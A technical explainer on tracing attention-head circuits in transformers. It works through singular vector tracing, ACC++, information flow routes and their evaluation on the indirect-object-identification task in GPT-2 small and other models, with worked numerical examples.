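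The counts on their own are weak evidence that the slices mean anything. The noise rule selects the few largest terms that can account for the total, and a few terms will often be enough even when the numbers are random. If 64 terms are drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero and their total is one standard deviation above zero, the largest four or five usually add up to at least that total. The differences between heads are more informative, since a previous-token head wouldn't have one slice and a duplicate-token head dozens by chance. The same slices also recur across prompts, which is further evidence, though some recurrence is expected because IOI prompts are so similar.

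### Why singular vectors might match features

In this literature, a feature is a direction in the residual stream that represents some property of a token, such as being a name. A selected slice identifies what the head is responding to if singular vectors coincide with features, but otherwise it may only be a convenient way to do the calculation.

Franco and Crovella give a reason to expect a match. Suppose a head has to give a high score to a destination vector x and a source vector y. Of all single-slice matrices of a given strength, the one that scores this pair highest has its query-side direction along x and its key-side direction along y. Training could therefore produce a slice for each pair of features the head has to recognise.

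The difficulty comes with several pairs, because singular vectors have to be perpendicular and features don't. For example, let a head in two dimensions respond equally to two pairs of features:

- x_1 = (1, 0) at the destination with y_1 = (1, 0) at the source
- x_2 = (0.6, 0.8) at the destination with y_2 = (0, 1) at the source

The matrix that adds these two responses has u_1 = (0.89, 0.45), which points halfway between x_1 and x_2. When only x_1 and y_1 are present, the first slice contributes 0.8 of the score of 1 and the second contributes 0.2. The decomposition is still sparse, but neither slice corresponds to a feature.

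SVT can still work despite this kind of mixing if the noise rule selects both slices, because together they span the same subspace as the two features. The contribution formula will still weight the directions imperfectly. Interpreting a single slice as a feature requires the stronger assumption that the features themselves are nearly perpendicular.

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, tested the idea in a toy model whose features they could observe directly. Each token vector in the model is a sum of features with random strengths. The features and one attention head are trained together so that the features in a token vector can be recovered from it, and so that the head attends to a source token when the destination token contains one feature of a specified pair and the source token contains the other.

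With 20 features in 10 dimensions and one specified pair, the head ended up with a single strong slice, whose query-side direction matched one feature of the pair and whose key-side direction matched the other. These two features also became perpendicular to the remaining 18. In a larger run with 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 specified pairs, all 40 features aligned with singular vectors. The pairs that the head was trained to score highest aligned first. The result held when the researchers varied the number of features, the head's dimension, the context length and the balance between the two training goals. It failed when each feature appeared in fewer than about 4% of tokens, because a specified pair then occurred too rarely for the head to learn it.

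A theorem in the same paper explains the case of a single pair. If the features are fixed, the best possible Ω has exactly one slice, with

u_1 ∝ (XX^T)^(−1) x_1 and v_1 ∝ (YY^T)^(−1) y_1

The columns of X and Y are the features that can appear at the destination and at the source. The inverse matrices correct for overlap between features. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, both corrections reduce to a constant, and the singular vectors coincide with x_1 and y_1.

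Two choices in the toy model favour a match. First, it requires features to be recoverable, which penalises overlap between them and pushes them towards perpendicular directions. A language model is not trained with that requirement. Second, the runs with several pairs give each pair a different target score. Equal targets would be a harder test, because singular vectors aren't unique when two slices have the same strength. In diag(4, 1, 1), for example, slices 2 and 3 have equal strength, so any two perpendicular directions in their plane would serve equally well.

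Features in real models also spread much less evenly than the theory assumes. A second theorem allows for some unevenness, but only up to 0.5 on a scale where 0 is perfectly even. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella estimated values between 10 and 55 for the layers of GPT-2 small. They took the features from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to describe a model's activations as sums of a few directions. When they imposed similar unevenness on the toy model, the average cosine between a feature and its best-matching singular vector stayed above 0.75. The toy model had only 10 dimensions, though, and a random direction in 10 dimensions already has an average cosine of about 0.6 with the closest of 10 perpendicular axes.

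The researchers also gave the head more pairs than it had dimensions. The pairs with the lowest target scores all shared the slice with the smallest singular value, where the head could no longer tell them apart. Most of the other slices still matched one pair each.

### Testing the idea in language models

No one has a list of the true features of GPT-2 or Pythia, so Franco, Loughridge and Crovella tested indirectly whether features in these models match singular vectors. If they do, and only a few relevant features are present, then only a few slices should contribute to the head's choice of token.

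To take the softmax into account, they subtracted the average score of the other source tokens from the score of the attended one, and split this difference into slices. They measured sparsity as

(average of |t_k|)² / average of t_k²

where t_k is the amount that slice k adds. The measure is 1 if all the amounts have the same size, and 1/64 if only one of 64 is nonzero. Applied to the terms 24, 2 and −3, it gives 0.48, on a scale that runs from 0.33 to 1 for three slices.

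In Pythia-160M, the measure fell during training for the heads and token pairs of a previously identified IOI circuit, as it had in the toy model. By the end of training, one to four slices were typically enough to account for the difference. The number of slices needed was also small for most, but not all, of the heads examined in GPT-2 small over 128 prompts.

When the researchers rotated the singular vectors at random but kept the singular values, the fall during training disappeared. This control makes the finding more convincing than the slice counts from 2024, because it shows that the sparsity depends on the particular directions rather than on a few dominant singular values.

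It still doesn't establish that the directions are features. In the two-dimensional example, the split is sparse even though the features match no singular vector. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella raise the possibility that some singular vectors follow directions that are overrepresented among the features in general. In Pythia, the largest contributions often came from slices with some of the smallest singular values. In the toy model, unrelated features end up together in the smallest slice when the head runs out of room. If real heads behave similarly, some of the slices that a trace relies on most could be mixtures of unrelated features.

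The evidence supports using singular vectors to find subspaces, provided other tests then check the edges. Interpreting an individual slice requires evidence about that slice.

### Layer normalisation

The example treats x_i as the vector that enters the head, but a real model applies layer normalisation first. Layer normalisation subtracts the vector's mean from each entry, divides the result by its size, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned constant. All of these steps but the division can be moved into the model's weights without changing its output. Franco and Crovella do this with TransformerLens, an open-source library for examining transformers. It centres every matrix that writes to the residual stream, so that outputs have a mean of zero, and merges the learned weights and constants into the next layer's matrices. These changes alter the singular vectors of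 Ω, so a tracer has to make them before decomposing it.

The division can't be moved because its size depends on the token, so SVT applies it as a scale factor to each upstream output at that token's position. If the factor were 0.5, a raw output of (3, 0, 0) would enter the calculation as (1.5, 0, 0). The correct factor is the downstream layer's, whichever layer the upstream head is in.

This keeps the sum exact for the run that took place. It doesn't predict exactly what would happen if a head's output were missing, because the remaining vector would have a different size, which would rescale all the other outputs.

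### The sign of a slice

Replacing u_k and v_k with −u_k and −v_k leaves a slice unchanged, and a computer may return either version. The contribution formula uses only one of the two vectors, so the choice affects its result. Suppose again that S contains slices 1 and 2. A head that wrote (1, 2, 0) should contribute 2 + 2 = 4. If the computer returned −u_2 and −v_2 instead of u_2 and v_2, the result would be 2 − 2 = 0.

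Franco and Crovella choose the sign that makes u_k · x_i positive, which also fixes the sign of v_k. Since the selected terms are positive, v_k · x_j is also positive. A positive contribution within a slice therefore always means that the upstream head raised the score. They have to choose the sign separately for each token pair, because the same slice can have opposite signs on different prompts.

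*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) handles the ambiguity in two other ways. It uses absolute values when measuring how strongly a word's vector lies along a head's top three singular vectors, and it treats the two opposite directions as separate features when looking for meanings. Absolute values work for measuring strength, but in a trace they would hide whether a head raises or lowers the score.

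### Query and key biases

GPT-2 adds a learned constant, or bias, to every query and every key. With the extra 1 that SVT appends to each token vector, Ω becomes

[ W_Q W_K^T, W_Q b_K ; b_Q^T W_K^T, b_Q^T b_K ]

where b_Q and b_K are the biases and the semicolon separates the two rows of blocks. After projecting a vector, SVT drops the extra coordinate, because the downstream head supplies the constant and no upstream head wrote it.

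Franco, Rohr and colleagues found a simpler solution for ACC++. They look for a vector in the residual stream that W_Q would turn into the query bias, and add it to the destination vector. They do the same for the key:

score(i, j) = (x_i + c_Q)^T Ω (x_j + c_K), where c_Q = (W_Q^†)^T b_Q and c_K = (W_K^†)^T b_K

The symbol † marks the pseudoinverse, which undoes multiplication by a matrix as far as possible. The calculation requires W_Q^† W_Q to equal the identity matrix, which it does if the columns of W_Q are independent. It is also numerically reliable only if W_Q doesn't stretch some directions vastly more than others. The condition number, the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest, measures this. It was below 1,000 for both W_Q and W_K in every head of GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, and usually far lower.

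In the example, let W_Q be diag(4, 1, 1), let W_K be the identity matrix and let the query bias be (2, 0, 1). Then c_Q is (0.5, 0, 1), and the destination vector becomes (2.5, 1, 4). The slices are now 30, 2 and −4, which sum to a score of 28 instead of 23. Slice 1 is still the only one selected, and the constant vector contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1 to it, as much as head B does. A trace should list this amount separately so that it isn't mistaken for an earlier head's contribution.

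The 2024 method and ACC++ decompose different matrices, so slice 5 of a head under one isn't necessarily slice 5 under the other. Results that refer to slices by number therefore don't transfer between the methods.

### Rotary position encoding

Pythia and Gemma-2 rotate each query and key according to position. If R_i and R_j are the rotations for the two positions, the score without biases is

score(i, j) = x_i^T W_Q R_i R_j^T W_K^T x_j

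The version of attention-causal communication before ACC++ used a different matrix for each distance between tokens. Each head therefore required many decompositions, and a slice at one distance had no fixed counterpart at another.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues move the rotations outwards, on to the token vectors, by defining

M_i = W_Q R_i W_Q^† and N_j = (W_K^T)^† R_j^T W_K^T

The score then becomes (x_i^T M_i) Ω (N_j x_j), with the original Ω = W_Q W_K^T for every pair of positions. Expanding this expression gives the inner products of matrices W_Q^† W_Q and W_K^T (W_K^T)^†. Both equal the identity matrix under the same condition as for the biases, so the expression reduces to the original formula. In Pythia, which has both biases and rotations, the constant vectors are added before the rotation.

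Because M_i and N_j are linear, a tracer can apply them to each upstream output separately. On the query side, the coordinate u_k · o_i becomes u_k · (M_i^T o_i), and on the key side v_k · o_j becomes v_k · (N_j o_j). The same output can therefore contribute different amounts at different positions, as it should in a head sensitive to distance.

The scores are exact, but the slices are chosen using a fixed Ω, the matrix for two tokens at distance zero, whose singular vectors generally differ from those of the matrix for the actual distance. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella tested this choice in a version of their toy model with rotations and a context of 16 tokens. They trained the head on three pairs of features whose target score did not depend on distance and one pair whose target score did. The singular vectors of the fixed Ω aligned with all four pairs. After training, the three pairs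 that did not depend on distance lay in coordinates that rotate slowly, where a difference of a few tokens in position has little effect. The experiment covered one small head, and they describe it as preliminary.

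## How projected tracing compares with tracing the whole residual stream

Singular vector tracing requires a decomposition of each head's Ω and a rule for selecting slices. It would be simpler to list the heads that wrote to a token and rank them by how much they added. Franco and Crovella tried both approaches in GPT-2 small and got usable results only with selected slices. But their version without projection used a formula that ignores one of the two tokens in the pair, so it is a poor test of whether projection is necessary.

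### Results with and without projection

The first comparison covered name movers 9.9 and 10.0 at the last token of IOI prompts. Head 9.9 has 108 upstream heads and head 10.0 has 120. In the 2022 circuit, the S-inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 feed both name movers at this token. Franco and Crovella calculated every upstream head's contribution twice, first with all 64 slices of the name mover's Ω and then with only the slices that the noise rule selects.

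With all the slices, many heads scored high and the four S-inhibition heads did not stand out. With the selected slices, many heads in the middle layers no longer looked important, and head 8.6 stood out for both name movers. Heads 7.3 and 7.9 also stood out for 9.9. Franco and Crovella do not list 8.10 among the prominent heads in either case.

They also traced the whole circuit with and without projection, starting from the three name movers on 256 prompts and keeping the edges that occurred in about two thirds of the prompts. A trace from these starting points can include at most 16 of the 26 reference heads. With projection, the trace contained 21 heads, including 11 of the 16. Without projection, it missed most of the reference heads and nearly all contributions through source tokens. Connections from early to late layers were the least reliable.

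A missing reference head isn't necessarily an error, because the 2022 circuit has gaps. Losing the source-token contributions is more serious, because path patching had independently shown that previous-token heads feed the keys of induction heads.

### What the unweighted sum leaves out

SVT's contribution formula leaves out v_k · x_j, the amount of each direction that the other token contains. This amount affects both the size and the sign of an upstream output's effect on the score. The sign matters most when the sum includes every slice, because under SVT's sign convention a positive contribution is certain to raise the score only in the selected slices. In many of the other slices v_k · x_j is negative, so a head that writes along u_k lowers the score even though the formula counts its output as a positive contribution.

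The exact contribution has a short formula, because the score is a linear function of each token's vector when the other stays the same:

- at the destination: o_i^T Ω x_j
- at the source: x_i^T Ω o_j

Both formulas use the whole output, with no selection of slices. In the three-dimensional example from the previous section, Ω is diag(4, 1, 1), x_i is (2, 1, 3) and x_j is (3, 2, −1), which gives these results for the three upstream heads:

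| Head | Output at the destination | Sum over all slices | Sum over the selected slice | Exact contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.5, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| B | (0.5, 0, 3) | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| C | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | (2, 1, 3) | 8 | 4 | 23 |

B ranks first in the sum over all slices because it wrote a large component along the third axis. The source token's component there is −1, so this part of B's output lowers the score by 3. A ranks first in the exact contributions, which add up to the score of 23. If a tracer keeps the fewest heads that supply 70% of the total, it draws edges from both B and A when it uses the sum over all slices, but only from A when it uses either of the other two columns.

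Each column compares the heads' outputs with a single vector. The exact contribution uses Ω x_j, which is (12, 2, −1) here. The sum over all slices uses (2, 1, 1), which has a cosine of 0.84 with the exact vector, and the sum over the selected slice uses (2, 0, 0), which has a cosine of 0.98. Selecting slices therefore helps in this example by removing the directions in which the unweighted formula is most wrong. It may have helped in the same way in the 2024 results, but both versions there used the unweighted formula, so the experiments can't show how much of the improvement came from this and how much from removing noise.

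The sign convention may also explain why the trace without projection lost the source tokens. The convention makes the destination token's component positive in every slice, so the total grows with each slice. At the source, the components are positive in some slices and negative in others, which cancels much of the total. The upstream heads that remain important after this cancellation could easily differ from prompt to prompt, and then few edges would occur often enough to pass the filter.

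This analysis follows from the formulas, and an experiment could check it directly by ranking the 108 heads upstream of 9.9 by o_i^T Ω x_j and seeing whether the S-inhibition heads rank highest. Until then, the 2024 comparison is good evidence against unweighted sums over the whole residual stream, but it doesn't show how well an exact sum would do.

### Using the exact contribution

Calculating the exact contribution takes little compute. For each downstream head and token pair, a tracer calculates Ω x_j once and takes its dot product with every upstream output. In a real model, these outputs have to include the embedding, the MLP outputs and any bias terms, or the dot products won't add up to the score.

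The destination and source contributions divide the same score in two different ways, so a tracer should not add them together. In the example, suppose head D writes (2, 4, 0) at the source token and another head, E, writes the remaining (1, −2, −1). Their exact contributions are 20 and 3, which again sum to 23. SVT's selected slice accounts for 16 of D's 20 points.

An exact share of one score still isn't a share of the attention, because the softmax depends on the differences between scores. In the earlier example where a competing token has the vector (3, −1, −1), A and B contribute exactly 0 to the difference between the two scores, and C contributes 3. A calculation on the whole residual stream therefore includes C's influence, which the selected slice misses. Franco and Crovella use a similar quantity in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, the score of the attended token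 minus the average score of the others.

If the exact contribution can be computed without slices, projection must be justified by what else the slices provide. Ω x_j changes with every source token, but a head's slices are the same for every prompt, so a tracer can check whether the same direction recurs. Slices can also show opposite effects within one output, such as the 6 and −3 points that make up B's total of 3. Interpreting what a head wrote, or removing only the relevant part, requires this breakdown.

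ACC++ combines the two approaches. Franco and colleagues project each upstream output onto each slice separately, then calculate the exact effect of each resulting piece on every source token's score. The effects from all components and slices add up exactly to the scores. The effects from a single component add up to that component's o_i^T Ω x_j.

### Tracing by attention weights alone

Earlier methods used less information than either version of SVT. Wu, Nguyen and Ong (2020), in *Structured Self-Attention Weights Encode Semantics in Sentiment Analysis*, introduced Layer-wise Attention Tracing, which uses only the attention weights. The method starts with a fixed amount of attention at the top of the model, usually 1, and passes it down layer by layer. Each position hands its share to the positions it attended to, in proportion to the weights:

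share of position j in layer l = Σ_i A_ij × share of position i in layer l + 1

At the bottom of the model, the method adds up the shares of all heads for each input word. Wu and colleagues applied this to two models, each with six layers of eight heads. One was trained to classify film reviews and the other to predict how positive or negative a speaker's story is. In both, words with high shares tended to be emotional, according to a human-labelled lexicon. This suggests that the models attended to relevant words, but it gives little information about how heads are connected.

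The formula can't reveal those connections, because it applies to each head separately. Head 3's share in one layer always passes to head 3 in the layer below, even though head numbers are arbitrary and any head can read what any earlier head wrote. The method also leaves out the MLPs and the residual connections, so it can't account for information that stays at its own token between layers.

Attention weights can be misleading even for finding important tokens. The 2026 paper *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* examines a transformer trained on a number-theory task, where input positions correspond to whole numbers. The paper reports that patching the activations at position 31 had the largest effect on the output, although that position received less than 1% of the attention in the head whose weights were tabulated. Position 11 was one of the two that received the most attention,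 but it wasn't among the ten with the largest effects. The weights did correctly show that prime positions matter in general.

An attention weight measures how strongly a head copies from a token, not what it copies. A head with a weight of 0.1 may move a much larger vector than a head with a weight of 0.9.

### Information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, developed a more complete method for tracing the whole residual stream. They represent the model as a graph whose nodes are the residual-stream vectors at each token after every attention block and MLP. An edge is anything that adds to a node: a head copying from a token, an MLP, or the residual connection that carries the previous vector forward.

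The trace starts from the final vector at the token where the model makes its prediction. It calculates the importance of every edge into that node, keeps those above a threshold τ, and repeats the process for the nodes those edges come from. Ferrando and Voita used thresholds between 0.01 and 0.04.

The importance of an edge depends on how close its vector z is to the resulting sum y:

proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖z − y‖₁, 0)

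Here ‖ ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Dividing each proximity by the total for all edges into the node gives importances that add up to 1. For a head, z is the source vector passed through the OV matrix and multiplied by the attention weight, so the method accounts for what the head copied as well as how strongly it attended.

The numerical example shows how this differs from measuring an effect on a particular head. Suppose A, B and C are in the same layer and nothing else contributes to the destination vector (2, 1, 3). The absolute values of its entries sum to 6, and the proximities are 1.5, 3.5 and 1, so the importances are 25%, 58% and 17%. B ranks first because it supplied most of the vector. A is far more important to the downstream head with Ω = diag(4, 1, 1), but the importance formula doesn't include Ω, so the percentages would be the same for any downstream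 head.

The method also treats attention weights as constants. It can show that a name mover copied from "Mary" to the last token, but it has no edge for whatever made the name mover attend to "Mary". S-inhibition heads can still appear in a route, since they write at the last token and may supply a noticeable part of its vector. But the method leaves out their influence on the name movers' queries, which is why they matter for IOI.

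Even so, the routes in GPT-2 small contained many of the heads from the 2022 circuit, along with several others that were active on nearly every prompt. Ferrando and Voita then ran the method on sentences with three different names and compared how often each head appeared in these and in the original prompts. The additional heads were equally common in both sets, so they probably perform general functions. Previous-token heads were also important in both. Routes for a second small model, OPT-125m, were similar.

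The comparison with other sentences is useful, but it weakens one of the method's claimed advantages. Ferrando and Voita object to patching partly because its results depend on which contrasting prompts a researcher chooses. Their method can list the heads that contributed to a prediction without such prompts, but it needs them to separate task-specific heads from general ones, so that separation also depends on the researcher's choice. In a task where the model completes a year with a later one, changing the starting year to 01 left the important heads almost unchanged, whereas changing it to 00 made several less important.

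The method is fast because it requires only one run of the model and no interventions. It took 5 seconds on 50 IOI prompts, compared with the 8 minutes reported for ACDC, an automated patching method, on the same task. This speed made it practical to study Llama 2-7B on 1,000 sentences of web text. Previous-token heads were almost always by far the most important heads in their layers, and other heads became important mainly for computer code, arithmetic or languages other than English.

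In Llama 2, the first full stop in a text often behaves like the start-of-text token. Its vector hardly changes through most layers, and later tokens attend to it much as they attend to the start-of-text token. This happened even when the full stop belonged to an abbreviation such as "St." SVT already excludes attention to the first token, and any attention-based tracer should probably treat the first full stop with the same caution in a model like Llama 2.

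### How well the routes predict behaviour

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, tested information flow routes on a benchmark for methods that locate circuits. They adapted the method to edges between heads and MLPs, and used each method's scores to build circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of a model's edges. They replaced everything outside each circuit with activations from a contrasting prompt. The benchmark score measures how far the circuit's behaviour is from the full model's, averaged over circuit sizes, so lower is better. The table compares the IOI results for information flow routes with those for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge.

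| Model | Information flow routes | Random edges | EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.01 |

The routes did worse than random edges on IOI in the two largest models. They beat random edges in eight of the 11 task-model combinations and scored highest, 0.22, on arithmetic in Llama-3.1. The good agreement with known heads in GPT-2 small therefore doesn't carry over reliably to other models.

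Part of the gap may come from a difference in aims. If a head does the same thing for both prompts, replacing its activation makes no difference, so including it doesn't raise the benchmark score. Information flow routes include such heads by design. If these heads rank above the task-specific ones, the smaller circuits will contain little that the benchmark measures and could score below random. The routes did better on another test, which used a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to implement a known IOI circuit. There they distinguished true edges from false ones as well as EAP-IG did. Both scored 0.71 on a scale where perfect separation is 1, while random edges scored 0.44.

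Mueller and colleagues call the method non-causal because it never tests what happens when an edge changes. Researchers still use it as a point of comparison. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) names it as an example of a circuit-finding method, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeats the method's benchmark scores for Llama-3.1, which average 0.59.

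### When projection gains little

Projection is most useful when a head reads only a few directions and other heads have written a lot in other directions. It helps less with a head that compares whole tokens. The duplicate-token head 3.0, for example, has a broad set of slices, so the selected subspace covers nearly everything the head reads and the projection removes little.

In an extreme three-dimensional case, let Ω be the identity matrix and let both tokens have the vector (2, 1, 3). The three slices add 4, 1 and 9 to the score. None is negative, so the noise rule discards nothing and the sum over selected slices equals the sum over all slices. That sum gives A, B and C contributions of 1.5, 3.5 and 1, while their exact contributions are 3, 10 and 1. Unlike in the earlier example, B's large component along the third axis raises the score.

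Projection also adds little if the only question is how many points each upstream head added to one score, because the exact contribution gives that number directly. This type of projection isn't available for an MLP, which has no QK matrix to supply the directions, and ACC++ doesn't trace which upstream components caused an MLP to write a signal. Information flow routes do continue through MLPs, but only by moving to the vector that the MLP read. They then rank whatever contributed to that vector by its share of the whole vector, including parts that may not have affected the MLP's output.

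## Pruning edges and following them upstream from token to token

When name mover 9.9 attends from the last token to "Mary", SVT calculates 216 contributions, one from each of the 108 upstream heads at each of the two tokens. Most are small. Franco and Crovella build a graph by keeping the largest contributors, checking where those heads attended, and repeating the calculation for each one. The graph depends on where the trace starts, which attention it follows and how many contributors it keeps.

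### What an edge records

An SVT edge has five parts:

- the upstream head
- the downstream head
- the destination token from which the downstream head attends
- the source token to which it attends
- which of these two tokens the upstream head wrote to

In the running example, head A wrote at the destination token i and head D wrote at the source token j. Their edges to the downstream head H are (A, H, i, j, destination) and (D, H, i, j, source). The last element also identifies which input to H changed, which is the query for A and the key for D. The tokens alone wouldn't always identify this, because i and j are the same when a head attends to its own token.

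An edge includes both tokens even though the upstream head wrote to only one, because the selected slices depend on the pair. It doesn't include the slices, so two prompts can share an edge that carries different signals. In ACC++, Franco and colleagues do include the slice in each edge. They found that the signals head 9.9 receives at the last token differ sharply between the two orders of the names, and that the typical circuits for each order have a negative cosine similarity. A trace that records only heads and tokens could show the same edges for both orders.

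### Where to start

The trace of the IOI circuit starts at name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, which directly affect the output. Wang and colleagues had identified these heads by path patching, which uses contrasting prompts, so this trace depended on such prompts even though SVT itself needs only one ordinary run of the model.

A tracer can avoid that dependence by measuring direct effects from the same run. The model has a learned output vector for every possible next token. The tracer subtracts the vector for "John" from the vector for "Mary", then takes the dot product of the result with a head's output at the last token. With an adjustment for the final layer normalisation, this gives the head's direct contribution to the logit difference. ACC++ also starts from components with a direct effect on the chosen logits.

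The starting heads limit what a trace can include. This trace cannot include anything in layer 11 or any head in layer 10 except 10.0, so it misses both negative name movers and most of the backup name movers.

### Which attention to follow

Under the 50% firing rule, a head can fire on at most one source token for each destination token. In a 14-token prompt, ignoring attention to the first token, this reduces the combinations of head and token pair to examine from 13,104 to at most 1,872.

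The 50% threshold prevents SVT from following diffuse attention. A head that gives 45% of its attention to "Mary" and 40% to "John" isn't firing on either, although it may copy both names to the output. The name movers, where the trace starts, give the indirect object an average weight of 0.59, so they probably fall below the threshold on a fair number of prompts. A trace that starts at a head that isn't firing returns nothing. Franco and Crovella see no conceptual obstacle to tracing heads with diffuse attention, but expect their causal paths and functions to be harder to identify.

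SVT also ignores attention to the first token, which is where inactive heads normally attend. This removes a large share of all attention. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, measured that share on 300 texts of ordinary language, mathematics problems and computer code, each 40 tokens long. The average attention weight from tokens in the second half of a text to the first token was 0.56 across all heads in layers 3 to 10, counting from zero.

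Their experiments suggest that most of this attention doesn't depend on what the first token is. Erasing the first word's embedding left the average at 0.56, while giving the first position the position embedding of the second reduced it to 0.02. The first layer's MLP turns the first position's embedding into a vector whose key matches the query bias of many later heads. The bias is the same for every destination token, so in these heads the first token gets a high score from every destination. Setting the query biases to zero reduced the average to 0.25. SVT traces only what heads write, so it would have missed both the MLP and the bias.

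Attention to the first token can still help explain why a head stayed inactive. In *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, Franco and Crovella traced this attention on IOI prompts to low-dimensional signals, which they call control signals. The signals were at the source token in GPT-2 and at the destination token in Gemma-2 2B.

The rule also requires care in choosing prompts, because GPT-2 adds no special token at the start of a text, so the first token is an ordinary word. If the sentence began with "Mary", SVT would discard the name movers' attention to that name along with the resting attention.

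### How many contributors to keep

SVT applies the 70% rule separately at each of the two tokens, keeping the fewest heads that together reach 70% of the total. At the destination token in the running example, A supplies 3 of 4, or 75%, so SVT keeps only A.

At the source token, D contributes 4 and head E, which wrote (1, −2, −1), contributes 2. D's share is 67%, so SVT keeps both heads, but a cutoff of 65% would have removed E. A tracer should therefore check whether an edge of interest remains after small changes in the cutoff.

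The total covers only attention heads. If an MLP had contributed 16 at the destination token, A would have supplied 3 of 20, or 15%, but SVT would still keep A because it supplied 75% of the heads' contribution. Because the rule is relative, SVT finds a leading head even when no head matters much.

Taken literally, the total also includes negative contributions. If three heads contributed 3, 2 and −2, the total would be 3 and the first head alone would exceed 70% of it. If the total counted only positive contributions, it would be 5, and SVT would keep the first two heads. An implementation should specify which total it uses.

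Multiplying the percentages along a chain of edges doesn't give a head's share of the final output, because each percentage refers to a different downstream head's attention score, and a head's output isn't proportional to its score.

### The recursion on one prompt

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" illustrates the recursion. The steps below follow connections from the 2022 circuit, but a trace of this exact sentence might keep other heads.

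1. The trace starts at name mover 9.9, with the last token, "to", as the destination. If 9.9 fires on "Mary", SVT selects the slices for this pair of tokens and ranks the upstream heads that wrote at "to" and at "Mary". Suppose it keeps the S-inhibition head 8.6, which wrote at "to". The edge is (8.6, 9.9, "to", "Mary", destination).
2. Since 8.6 wrote at "to", that token is now 8.6's own destination. SVT checks 8.6's attention from there to every available source token and finds that it fires on the second "John". It selects slices from 8.6's Ω and ranks the heads in layers 0 to 7 at both tokens. Suppose it keeps the induction head 5.9, which wrote at the second "John".
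3. The second "John" becomes 5.9's destination token. Head 5.9 fires on "went", the token after the first "John". Among the heads that wrote at "went", SVT keeps the previous-token head 4.11.
4. With "went" as its destination, 4.11 fires on the first "John". SVT then looks for contributors in layers 0 to 3.

Every step moves to an earlier layer, so each branch ends at layer 0 at the latest. A branch ends sooner if the upstream head isn't firing or fires on the first token. SVT has already recorded the edge from that head, so the head stays in the graph with no incoming edges. Such a head may have received its information from several tokens at once, so it isn't necessarily where the information originated.

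Different branches often reach the same firing. For example, tracing upstream from either head 9.9 or head 10.0 can lead to head 8.6 attending from "to" to the second "John". Franco and Crovella's published pseudocode retraces the firing each time and adds the same edges to the list again. Storing completed firings avoids the extra work. When combining prompts, a tracer should also count each edge only once per prompt, or edges in early layers will appear more frequent just because more branches reach them.

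At each step, the recursion traces what directed a head's attention, not where the information it copied came from. Step 2 identifies heads that made 8.6 attend to the second "John", but not how the information that 8.6 passed to 9.9 got into the vector there. In the 2022 circuit, several duplicate-token and induction heads supply this information through 8.6's values, and SVT has no edge for that connection.

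### The graph from 256 prompts

Franco and Crovella ran this procedure on their 256 IOI prompts, which use the 2022 templates and 106 names. To combine the results, they labelled each token by its role, such as the indirect object or the last token, because the same role falls at different positions in different sentences. They then dropped edges that appeared fewer than 65 times, which is about a quarter of the prompts if each edge counts once per prompt.

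The combined graph broadly matches the 2022 circuit in which heads are connected and through which tokens, but it shows redundancy in more detail. Parallel paths, concentrated in layers 7 to 9, connect S-inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 and the three name movers, so a layer-7 head may influence a name mover both directly and through 8.6.

The graph also contains the early contributions at the indirect object that the 2022 search left out. An ACC++ trace suggests what such contributions might contain. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads write a signal at "Kelly" that an automatic labelling procedure described as marking the second item in a parallel pair. Kelly's place in the pair doesn't depend on which name the sentence repeats later, but it helps the model pick out "Kelly" after processing the rest of the sentence.

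Several active heads in the graph are not in the 2022 circuit. Head 2.8 attends to the verb of giving and feeds both 4.11 and 8.6. Head 4.3 attends to the last token, which is always a preposition in these prompts, and the token before it. Heads 0.9 and 0.11, in the first layer, also feed several later heads. When Franco and Crovella removed the signals on individual edges, including those from 2.8, the model usually did worse on the task, so the new heads are not simply errors in the trace.

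### Overlap with the 2022 circuit

The precision of 0.52 and recall of 0.69 come from a reduced graph, for which Franco and Crovella raised the cutoff to 170 occurrences. Precision is 11/21 because 11 of the graph's 21 heads belong to the 2022 circuit. Recall is 11/16 because Franco and Crovella counted only the 16 reference heads they considered reachable from the name movers.

These 16 are the previous-token, duplicate-token, induction, S-inhibition and name-mover heads. The backup name movers 9.0 and 9.7 could also appear in the trace, because both are upstream of 10.0. If they should be counted and the trace includes neither, recall drops to 11/18, or 0.61.

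The starting heads have a larger effect on the figures. These three name movers come from the reference circuit, so finding them in the result isn't evidence that the method works. Assuming the reduced graph contains all three, excluding them leaves 18 heads in the trace and 13 in the reference, with 8 in both, so precision is 0.44 and recall is 0.62. Both figures also compare only heads, so a trace could score well while connecting the right heads through the wrong tokens.

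### Edges that disappear in the count

The higher cutoff favours mechanisms that the model uses on nearly every prompt. If each order of the names occurs in half of the 256 prompts, an edge that occurs in all prompts with one order and none with the other appears 128 times. It passes the cutoff of 65 but not the cutoff of 170. An edge specific to one of the 15 templates would appear about 17 times and fail both.

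With a lower cutoff, the graph could contain a path that the model never used on any prompt. For example, one edge might occur only with the first order of the names and another only with the second. Each would appear in 128 of the 256 prompts, and both would stay in the graph. At a cutoff of 170, any two surviving edges must occur together in at least 84 prompts, since 170 + 170 − 256 = 84. This makes such paths less likely, though a path of several edges still might not occur in full on any one prompt.

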